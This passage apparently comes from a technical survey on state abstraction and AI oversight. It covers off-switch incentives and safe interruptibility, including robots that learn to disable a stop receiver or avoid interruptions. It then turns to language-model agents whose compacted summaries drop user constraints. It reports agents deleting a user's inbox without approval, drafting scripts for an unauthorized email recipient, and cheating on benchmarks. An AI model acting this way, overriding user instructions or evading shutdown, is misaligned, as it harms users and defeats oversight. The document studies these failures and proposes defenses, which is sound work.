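| How the signal matters | Value in observing it | Incentive to respond | Incentive to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| It affects neither movement nor reward | No | No | No |
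| It halts the robot through a receiver the robot can disable | Possible | Possible | Possible, over the receiver and the halt |
| The robot pays a penalty for moving while it is on, based on a record it can't influence | Possible | Possible | None over the signal or the record |

Everitt and colleagues remark that designers may want a system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. The version with the receiver shows that this incentive isn't enough, because the robot can respond to the signal without obeying it. If the robot sees the supervisor's decision before its first step, its best policy is to drive off when the signal is off and disable the receiver when the signal is on.

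With a penalty of 0.4 per move, by contrast, the robot at the start stays put when the signal is on and has no reason to tamper with anything. The value-preserving conditions can't distinguish this design from the one with the receiver, because they keep the signal in both. The good result also depends on there being no arrow from the robot's decision to the signal. If the robot could persuade the supervisor to switch the signal off, a path would run from its decision through the signal to its reward.

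The criteria can be applied only if the designer knows the causal structure, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) notes that a diagram can rule out a reason to influence something but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

### Interruptions that leave no trace in the learned values

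If something outside the planner enforces the stop, the planner doesn't need to represent the signal. The problem is then to keep the agent from learning to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside and 1 for carrying one in from outside. Half of the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. An attempt outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the designer wanted it to fetch boxes.

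Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the world:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{INT}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta_t I(s))\, \pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{INT}$ is what it does when interrupted, such as standing still. $I(s)$ indicates whether state $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ caps the probability that the agent follows it. This cap starts below 1, so that the agent can still explore, and rises toward 1. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be optimal if it were never interrupted again.

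Whether this happens depends on which future action the agent uses to update its values. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, two standard algorithms move their estimate of the action's value toward different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{next}).$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes, even if a supervisor forced it.

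Suppose a supervisor stops the grid robot whenever it enters L2 by making it stay there. Under Sarsa, the values of staying in L2 and of moving right from L1 both fall toward 0 as the interruptions become reliable. The robot learns to avoid the supervisor by taking the upper row, worth 0.656. Q-learning still values moving right from L1 at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, because the best action in L2 would be to continue without the interruption, so the robot keeps entering L2 and being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, but Sarsa can be made so by sampling the next action in its update from its own policy instead of the interrupted one.

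This deliberate ignorance also extends to changes that the agent should take into account. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to anything that changes an agent's actions after it chooses them. The study trained four algorithms on Leike and colleagues' off-switch task and on a task where drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes later actions partly random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method, which searches directly for policies with high reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. To get both right, the designer has to decide which changes count as interruptions and which as part of the world, for instance by recording the action that a drunk agent intended.

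The agent also needs to know about some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that someone switches off every night at 2 a.m. It shouldn't resist, but it should first put down what it is carrying. An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to put anything down. They suggest that such interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Planning as if without influence

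Other designs give the planner a deliberately inaccurate model. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent earns reward by staying in a blue cell, and a person can use a button to move it away. If this happens during ordinary training, the agent learns to walk to the button, disable it and return. A modified button moves the agent's body but leaves its internal state in the blue cell, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the button. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes this a general method, including for an emergency stop button. The agent computes the best action in the inaccurate model, then takes that action in the real world.

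Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, specify which part of the model to change. They divide the state into a robust part and a delicate part $Z$. A part of the state is delicate if it is subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are one example. In simplified notation, the agent then chooses

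$$\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\,\big],$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would develop under a default action $\bar a$. The rest of the world responds to the agent's action, but the delicate part develops as if the agent had taken the default. The designer can estimate that development from a trusted policy or from how $Z$ usually changes, or simply hold $Z$ fixed.

If the receiver on the grid is delicate, disabling it takes an extra step and has no benefit in the planning model, where the receiver still works afterward. Driving off is worth $0.81(1-p)$ and disabling the receiver first is worth $0.729(1-p)$, so disabling it is never better.

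The agent can still observe the delicate state, which it could not do if the state were dropped altogether. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short one for 10, but a person blocks the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path. If a random action puts the person in the river, however, the second agent notices and takes the short path. An abstraction that merged the person's two positions would also have removed the agent's ability to respond to this change.

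The method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects of ordinary behavior are unlikely to harm it. The vase isn't stable, because it stands on the robot's shortest route and the robot breaks it despite having no incentive to do so. If the receiver stood in L3 in place of the vase, the robot would destroy the receiver in the same way.

Declaring the vase delicate could even make matters worse, because removing the planner's incentive to influence the vase also removes its incentive to protect it. A penalty of 0.25 for breaking the vase is enough to make a planner over ground states take the detour. But if the planning model holds the vase's condition fixed at "intact", driving through L3 never breaks the vase in the model, so the planner predicts no penalty and takes the direct route.

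Farquhar and colleagues' second test is an example of instability. Simulated users become more interested in whatever topics a recommender shows them, and the researchers treated their preferences as delicate. All three ways of estimating the default reduced preference drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A single counterexample can prove a system unstable, but the researchers regard proving stability as an open challenge. They also note that designers need a causal graph of the situation, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice.

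### How what each side knows changes deference

An agent may also defer because its supervisor knows something it doesn't. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this in 2017 as the off-switch game. An AI can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Both want the same payoff $u$, but only the person knows what it is. The expected payoff of waiting is $\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]$, because the person blocks the action when it would do harm. This is at least as high as $\max(\mathbb{E}[u],0)$, the best the AI can expect by deciding alone. If $u$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the expected payoff is 0.5 for waiting and 0 for deciding alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the result also depends on the AI being unable to get the same information elsewhere. If it can, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

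*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a person and an AI who each know something the other doesn't. In its example, the person wants to delete files and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

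| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$ if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. The person can then infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. So even when the person is rational and shares the AI's goals, the AI's best policy sometimes bypasses the switch.

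The AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, more information can make the AI defer more or less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI waits with both types of code when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the whole number, the AI waits with only one type, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The first digit is an abstraction that merges 1.0 with 1.1, so the person's coarser view produced more deference. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the AI less information can make it defer less, so hiding facts from an agent is not a reliable way to make it defer.

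The agent defers less only under policies with the highest payoff, so this isn't a loss by the game's own standard. It becomes a problem if the payoff omits something people care about, as the grid robot's reward omits the vase. The model also assumes a single round, a rational person and no penalty for seeking approval. Garber and colleagues don't know how often their counterintuitive cases arise in practice.

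### What an approval covers

A person who reviews an abstract plan has a similar problem, even if the agent always asks first. In the file-deletion example, a person on version 2.0 approves "run the code" because it is worth 2 on average, but that approval covers both modern code, worth 5, and legacy code, worth −1. On version 1.0, the person refuses both, including the legacy code that would have been worth 3.

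Plans with several steps can cover more cases. The earlier plan of moving "closer" four times from U1 permits four routes, depending on which column the robot moves down in. Only the route that goes down in the last column spares an intact vase. Someone who approves the plan with the upper row in mind hasn't approved the route the robot will take.

The survival test from the beginning applies here, with executions in place of states. Approving a plan settles whether the vase survives only if the outcome for the vase is the same in every execution the plan permits. Otherwise, the reviewer must judge the plan by an average, which can hide a rare harm, or by its worst execution, which means rejecting plans that would have gone well.

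A plan may not specify the route, or it may not fully specify the starting state. For example, "right, right, right" from L1 specifies every move, but it does harm only if the vase is still intact, and a reviewer who sees only positions and moves can't tell whether it is.

If a fixed rule turns abstract actions into movements, the reviewer can inspect that rule once and work out which route each plan will produce. This helps less when the rule is a learned policy that keeps changing or responds to details the reviewer doesn't see. The reviewer can also attach a condition. "Move closer four times without entering L3" leaves only the harmless route. But the reviewer has to think of the vase, and the part of the system that chooses the movements has to receive the condition and be able to check it. A language-model agent can lose the condition if it continues from a summary that omits it.

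## Language-model agents that continue from a summary of their own history

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, a text containing its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, and writes the next action, such as a command to run or an email to send. A program called the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the context. The context grows with every step, but the model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window. When the context gets too long, most scaffolds replace the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction, and the agent continues from the shortened context.

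### Compaction step by step

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write one round of compaction as

$$M_t = \mathcal{C}(P, M_{t-1}, H_t, R_t), \qquad X_t = P \oplus M_t \oplus R_t,$$

where $\oplus$ joins texts. $P$ is a fixed part that the scaffold never compresses, $M_{t-1}$ is the previous summary, $H_t$ is the history since then, and $R_t$ is the most recent interaction. A round has four steps.

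1. The scaffold checks whether the context has passed a set length. This is usually 90–95% of the window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. It can be much less, since Anthropic recommends 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads, as Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, note.
2. The scaffold asks a compressor $\mathcal{C}$, often the same model that does the task, to summarize $M_{t-1}$ and $H_t$.
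3. It discards both and gives the agent the new context $X_t$.
4. The agent works on until the context is full again. The next summary is then partly a summary of this one.

The full history corresponds to the ground state, the summary to the abstract state, and the compressor to the abstraction function. The fiber of a summary is the set of all histories that could have produced it. Suppose two histories of an inbox cleanup are identical except that in one the user said "delete nothing until I confirm", and both produce the summary "found 40 promotional emails, next step: delete them". The instruction fails the survival test, and an agent that reads only the summary will treat both users alike.

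The weighting function has a counterpart as well. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the belief of an agent that has read only a summary $m$ as an average over the histories $h$ behind it:

$$P(s \mid m) = \sum_h P(h \mid m)\, P(s \mid h).$$

If one in ten of those histories contained the ban on deleting, the agent should give the ban a probability of 10%. That may be too low to change what it does, just as averaging diluted the penalty for the vase.

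A summary should preserve the agent's ability to continue the task. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making this a formal objective. It trains the agent to write its own summaries and rewards both summaries and actions according to whether the final solution is correct. It deliberately adds no separate reward for summary quality, because a hand-designed measure may not reflect which details help the agent continue. The method raised one model's success rate on a set of programming tasks by 5.5 points, to 56.0%, and developers have since used it to train the open model GLM-5.2. But an instruction that doesn't affect whether the solution is correct doesn't affect the reward either, so a summary can omit it without lowering the reward.

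*SUMONE* (2026) instead scores summaries during training by how well another model can use them to restore masked parts of the history. This favors summaries that keep a rule even if the task doesn't need it, though perhaps only slightly. If the masking is random, a 20-token rule in a 100,000-token history contributes very little to the loss, just as the supervisor's lamp contributed very little to the image reconstruction error.

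### Where the correspondence is loose

An abstraction function always maps the same ground state to the same abstract state, but a language model samples its output, so one summary of a history can keep a rule that another summary of the same history omits.

A compressor can also write things that never happened. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries by the compressor of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on tasks that an agent carries out in simulated apps. For up to 68% of the entries under "open to-dos", a judge model found no source in the environment's outputs or the previous summary. They also traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. In 15 runs the compressor had changed the meaning of a constraint by rewording it. One user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request".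 The to-do was to send the list, so the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for. The user's original wording was still in the fixed part $P$ of the context, so an agent may follow a misleading summary even when the distinction it needs has survived compaction. However, omissions seem to be more common than additions. They accounted for about 90% of the failures caused by compaction in the coding and web-search runs that Chen, Pan and colleagues studied.

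The correspondence is also loose because the agent can look beyond its summary, for example by reopening a file or rerunning a test. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) separates information that the agent can query again from information that depends on the history. When a summary omits the first kind, such as the names of the files the agent has edited, the agent spends extra steps looking it up. The second kind usually includes a user's remark that one of those files is off limits. If the summary omits that, the agent can't recover it with a query and continues without it.

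Some scaffolds save the full history to disk so that the agent can recover details missing from the summary. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) argues for keeping old evidence recoverable, because a summary can keep the conclusion that a function causes a bug but drop the observations the agent would need to revise it. A failing test can prompt the agent to check those observations, but a forgotten prohibition gives it no such prompt, because the forbidden action usually works.

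### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The request ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (*OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, Tom's Hardware). The agent started deleting anyway. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer it was working on (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Fortune).

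Yue said the setup had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one.

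Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the incident. An agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it, and a scripted user message such as "continue" told the agent to go on but did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterward it deleted email without approval in 30 of them.

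The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted the instruction (37%). When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because the summary still described deleting as the task.

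In the same paper, Wang and colleagues measure how often such instructions survive in general. They wrote 15 of them, inserted each into the first user message of histories of about 100,000 tokens, and had several compressors summarize the result. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. (Salle and colleagues cite this benchmark as COMPINT, but it is now called CONPACT.) Retention was much higher in shorter histories, reaching about 90% on one of the three datasets at 10,000 tokens. The summaries stayed roughly the same size, so those of the longer histories had to cover ten times as much text in the same space. Adding the words "This is an important constraint" helped somewhat, raising retention from 24% to 38% with the best open-weight compressor on that dataset.

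### What agents do once the rule is gone

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the consequences more broadly. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some routine work, the agent receives a request it can't fulfill without breaking the rule. A program then checks the agent's final action for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field. Seven models each did nine such tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions, 189 of them with ordinary compaction.

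With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

Chen had another model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Violations occurred in none of the 90 sessions where the summary contained it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These counts include sessions in which Chen had tampered with the history to cause the rule to be lost. But a majority vote of three judge models on 81 compaction sessions gave almost the same result, 0% and 40%.

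Omitting the rule from the summary probably caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when Chen removed it from the summary, and in none when Chen put it back. This makes it unlikely that the split arose because some tasks are both harder to summarize and easier to get wrong. Context length alone wasn't the cause either, since the same model never broke a rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens.

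If the loss happens in the summary, it should matter which model writes the summary. Chen had three models write summaries for one another and recorded how often the acting model broke the rule, running 15 sessions per combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

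GLM looked safe in the main test because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the rule in more than half of the sessions. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent, which fits the middle row well but the top row less well. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, so the choice of agent still matters once a rule is lost.

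The kind of rule makes an even larger difference. Five of the nine tasks used rules specific to one organization, and the other four used norms that most models have already learned in training.

| Organization's own rule | Rise in violations | General safety norm | Rise in violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write email only in English | 67 points | Don't delete production data | 14 points |
| No email outside the company | 62 points | Don't read out secret keys | 10 points |
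| Status reports go through a set channel | 43 points | Don't disclose personal data | 0 points |
| No purchases above $100 | 43 points | Don't switch off audit logs | 0 points |
| Deploy only in an approved region | 33 points | | |

The averages are 50 points and 6 points. Here again, the summary is not the agent's whole state, because training has also stored some norms in the model's weights, which compaction doesn't change. "Ask me before you delete anything" isn't one of these norms, since deleting email is normally acceptable. A developer who tests a compacted agent only on leaking passwords or personal data would therefore get a reassuring result but learn little about whether the agent still follows rules a particular user has added.

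When Chen cut the permitted summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, with the rate reaching 78% after four rounds.

### Stable scores and missing rules

A developer who watches only task performance may not notice any of this. Salle and colleagues ran agents on tasks that take hours, such as replicating a research paper or rebuilding a command-line program from its behavior. They varied the context length at which compaction starts from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38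 on the paper-replication tasks at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward.

The program-rebuilding benchmark has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The score is the share of tests that the new program passes, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent still has the rules. The rules are therefore an unrewarded feature in nearly the sense of the earlier proof. The summaries often left them out, even though the summarization prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

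| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries with all three missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

On average across the models, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to each summary building on an earlier one, with nothing to restore a lost rule. The mix of models probably contributes too. At the lowest setting, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the figures for late compactions come mostly from the models that drop more rules.

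The study doesn't show that lost rules led to cheating, because in the runs with cheating, it had begun before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead to lost rules, because an agent taking a forbidden shortcut has little reason to restate the rule against it.

They also looked at 44 recorded sessions from the SWE-chat dataset, in which real users worked with a coding agent. A model identified 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied when compaction occurred. The next summary preserved 81% of them. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change or do.

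Salle and colleagues had expected this pattern. An agent that forgets that a button was required may still find the button in the code it has written, but the code won't contain an instruction to pause for review between phases.

### How far the test settings carry over

Several features of these experiments make the losses look larger than they would be in everyday use. Chen deliberately set a tight limit of 15 words, whereas the OpenClaw summaries that Min and Chen examined had about 40 entries each. Each of Chen's sessions also ended with a request to do what the rule forbade, which may never happen in a real session. In Wang and colleagues' chat dataset, each history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a compressor might reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as expired.

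That last objection doesn't fully explain the losses, because in another of their datasets each history was a single continuous research session, and the compressors still kept only about 5% of the inserted instructions on average. They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and no compressor kept more than 28.6% of them. The contrast with the 81% in SWE-chat probably has more to do with the models, since Wang and colleagues mainly tested smaller open-weight compressors. Their one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 7% and 98% depending on the dataset. Salle and colleagues say newer models may write better summaries, in which case the problem would shrink over time.

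The more realistic data, though, are not very reassuring about the rules that matter most to oversight. If summaries drop about 37% of prohibitions, and agents then break a dropped prohibition in about 38% of the cases where it applies, then prohibitions are dropped and broken in roughly 14% of the cases where they apply. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different models and tasks. It also covers only one compaction, and long runs have many.

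A rule's position in the context matters at least as much as how aggressively the scaffold compresses. Many scaffolds never compress the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Chen placed the same organizational rules in different positions and found that violations did not rise when the rules were in the system message, but rose by 50 points when they were in a user's instruction and by 45 when they were in the agent's memory. Rules that a company writes into the system message are therefore fairly well protected, unlike an "ask me first" that a user adds in the middle of a conversation.

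Off-the-shelf software reproduces the effect under such conditions, although the tests still used Chen's sessions. With the summarization component of LangMem, a memory library, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 sessions and GLM in 70%. AutoGen's buffer, which keeps only the most recent messages, dropped the rule every time.

There is little evidence from actual deployments. Besides Yue's inbox, there is a case from OpenAI's internal reports, quoted in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026). After a context reset in October 2026, an agent abandoned its task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to an email, but never ran them. As Zava points out, one case doesn't show how often this happens. Compaction can also make an agent do too much in ways other than losing a rule. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared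 the next actions that agents choose from a summary and from the full history. The actions differed most when the task needed nothing further, because agents with a summary more often kept going.

### Pinning rules outside the summary

Agents in Chen's tests nearly always followed a rule that survived compression, so the obvious remedy is to exempt rules from compression. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the scaffold copies each rule into a protected buffer, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary context.

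The agent's abstract state now consists of the summary and the pinned text, so histories with different pinned rules can no longer map to the same state. Pinning a known rule is about as small an addition as adding one variable to the grid robot's position.

But a person or program must first recognize the rule. Chen's method needs rules that can be quoted and does not cover implicit ones. Wang and colleagues automate this step with a small language model that reads only the user's messages and keeps a separate list of constraints, which the scaffold appends to each summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the inserted instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, compliance with the instructions rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. As described, the small model only adds to the list, so removing an instruction that the user has withdrawn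 would require another mechanism.

Other checks on summaries might not protect rules. Chen, Pan and colleagues let the agent continue from the full history while the compressor works, then test whether the summary contains what the agent used in those steps. The overlap lasts two to four steps on average, so the check would not catch a missing prohibition that becomes relevant only an hour later. Min and Chen made agents more reliable by deleting summary entries that had no source in the environment's outputs or the previous summary. In their tests, the user's request stayed in the fixed part of the context. In a longer conversation, the filter would also have to count the user's later messages as sources, or it could delete instructions that a supervisor added partway through.

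Pinning a rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, and in the inbox experiment some agents deleted email even with the instruction in their context. Zava therefore proposes treating every compaction as a new session for permissions. A record that the agent can read but not change lists the task, the permitted actions and the date on which the approval expires. The scaffold reloads this record before the agent can use a tool again, and a gateway refuses any action outside it, regardless of any earlier approvals in the summary. This would enforce a rule such as "delete nothing without confirmation" even if every summary had lost it. A request to keep changes small, or to work carefully around someone else's code, is much harder to turn into a condition that a gateway can check, so such instructions still have to reach the agent through its context.

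## Abstractions that may err only on the side of caution

A gateway that refuses every action outside an agent's permission record will sometimes block a harmless action, but it won't let a forbidden one through. Formal verification, the field that proves mathematically what a program or machine can do, builds abstractions on the same principle. These abstractions can raise false alarms, but they cannot hide a hazard that someone has labeled unsafe.

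### What an over-approximation can prove

Verification researchers call such an abstraction an over-approximation. It follows two rules:

1. An abstract state is unsafe if any ground state in its fiber is unsafe.
2. An abstract state has a transition to another one if any member of its fiber can move into the other fiber.

The first rule marks an abstract state as unsafe if any ground state in its fiber is unsafe, as a safety certificate requires. If a path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ in the ground model ends in an unsafe state, then $\phi(s_0), \phi(s_1), \dots, \phi(s_n)$ is a path in the abstract model by the second rule, and it ends in an unsafe abstract state by the first. So if a search of the abstract model finds no path to an unsafe state, the ground model has none either.

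The reverse fails because an abstract path can join steps from different members of a fiber. One member may lead to harm even if no reachable member does. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) proves a similar asymmetry for probabilistic systems. Safety formulas, such as "the probability of a collision is at most 1%", carry over from the abstract state to the ground state. Liveness formulas, which express that something can happen, carry over only from the ground state to the abstract state. An abstract path to the goal therefore doesn't prove that the robot can reach it.

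An over-approximation records that an action can cause harm if it can do so in any state in the fiber, however little weight that state has. A planner that must avoid harm then rules out the action across the whole fiber, even in states where it is safe. Averaging makes the opposite mistake, as in the earlier example where one dangerous state in a fiber of 100 was too rare to change the plan.

### Splitting states when an alarm is false

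Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the removal of false alarms. Their method is a loop:

1. Build an over-approximation.
2. Search it for a path to harm. If there is none, the proof is complete.
3. Follow the path in the ground model. If it exists there, the hazard is real.
4. If it doesn't, split an abstract state so that the path disappears, and return to step 2.

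Kroening, Groce and Clarke describe the loop for C programs and require the first step to produce a safe abstraction "by construction". This matters because the later steps only remove false alarms and do not check for transitions that the first step left out.

On the vase grid, suppose the vase is intact, L3 is unsafe, and someone wants to check the plan "up, right, right, right, down". The first abstraction ignores the row in columns 1, 2 and 4 but keeps U3 and L3 separate because only L3 is unsafe, which gives five abstract states.

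The first search finds the path column 1, column 1, column 2, L3. This path is false because the real robot is in U2 after two moves and only L2 leads right into L3, so the loop splits column 2. The second search finds column 1, column 1, L2, L3. This path is also false, because the robot is in U1 after its first move and only L1 leads right into L2. The loop then splits column 1, and the third search finds no path to harm, so the plan is safe. The final abstraction has seven states. Column 4 is still merged because no path to harm ran through it.

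The gain is larger in bigger systems. The conference version of *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) reports experiments on designs including a Fujitsu chip with about 500 latches. If each latch stores one bit, together they have about $3 \times 10^{150}$ possible settings, too many to list.

When a safety requirement limits the probability of harm, one path is usually not enough to prove a violation. For example, a thousand harmful paths with a probability of 0.002% each add up to 2%, which exceeds a limit of 1%. The counterexample is then a small part of the model in which the total probability of harm exceeds the limit.

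### Ranges of probability

Almost any action might go wrong, so a planner usually needs to know how likely harm is. Instead of averaging over a fiber, the designer can record the lowest and highest probability among its members:

$$\underline{T}(x' \mid x,a) = \min_{s \in \phi^{-1}(x)} \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(x')} T(s' \mid s,a), \qquad \overline{T}(x' \mid x,a) = \max_{s \in \phi^{-1}(x)} \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(x')} T(s' \mid s,a).$$

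A model with such ranges is an interval Markov decision process. A robust Markov decision process is more general because it allows any set $\mathcal{P}(x,a)$ of probability distributions over the next abstract state. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, call an abstraction sound if this set contains the true distribution for every ground state in a safe fiber.

To find the worst case, the planner imagines an adversary who picks a distribution from the set at every step. For a plan $\pi$, the upper bound on the probability of harm satisfies

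$$\overline{H}(x) = \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(x,\pi(x))} \sum_{x'} \mu(x')\, \overline{H}(x'),$$

where $\overline{H}$ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 once the task has ended safely. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower bound. The true probability lies between the two for every ground state in the fiber.

Suppose the grid robot takes the upper row, and a cart stands beside either U2 or U3 and never moves. The robot hits the cart with probability 0.1 when it passes, so the true risk is 0.1 wherever the cart stands. An abstraction that keeps only the robot's position gives a range of 0 to 0.1 for the collision probability at each cell. The adversary can choose 0.1 both times, as if the cart had followed the robot, so the worst-case risk is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$.

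| Abstract state at the start | Lower bound | Upper bound | Within a limit of 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split: cart's place unknown | 0 | 0.19 | Undecided |
| After the split: cart beside U2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| After the split: cart beside U3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |

Before the split, the planner can't approve the route, although it meets the limit in both cases. Averaging with equal weights gives a risk of 0.05 at each cell and 0.0975 in total. This is closer to the true risk but too low, so with a limit of 0.098, an averaging planner would approve a route that exceeds the limit.

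### When finer cells don't help

Physical systems have infinitely many states, so designers divide the state space into cells. Gracia and Lahijanian also divide the random noise into regions of known probability and compute the set of states that a cell can reach under each region. A noise region counts toward the lower bound on the probability of reaching a target cell only if the whole reachable set lies inside that cell, and toward the upper bound if any part of the set does.

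Separate probability ranges for each cell lose information about combinations of cells. Suppose that from every state in a fiber, an action leads to a safe area or an unsafe area with probability 0.5 each. With one cell per area, the model gives the risk as exactly 0.5. Suppose each area is then divided into a left and a right cell, and some states in the fiber always lead to the left cells while the others always lead to the right cells. All four cells then have a range from 0 to 0.5. The adversary can put 0.5 on each of the two unsafe cells or on each of the two safe ones, so the bounds on harm widen from exactly 0.5 to anything between 0 and 1.

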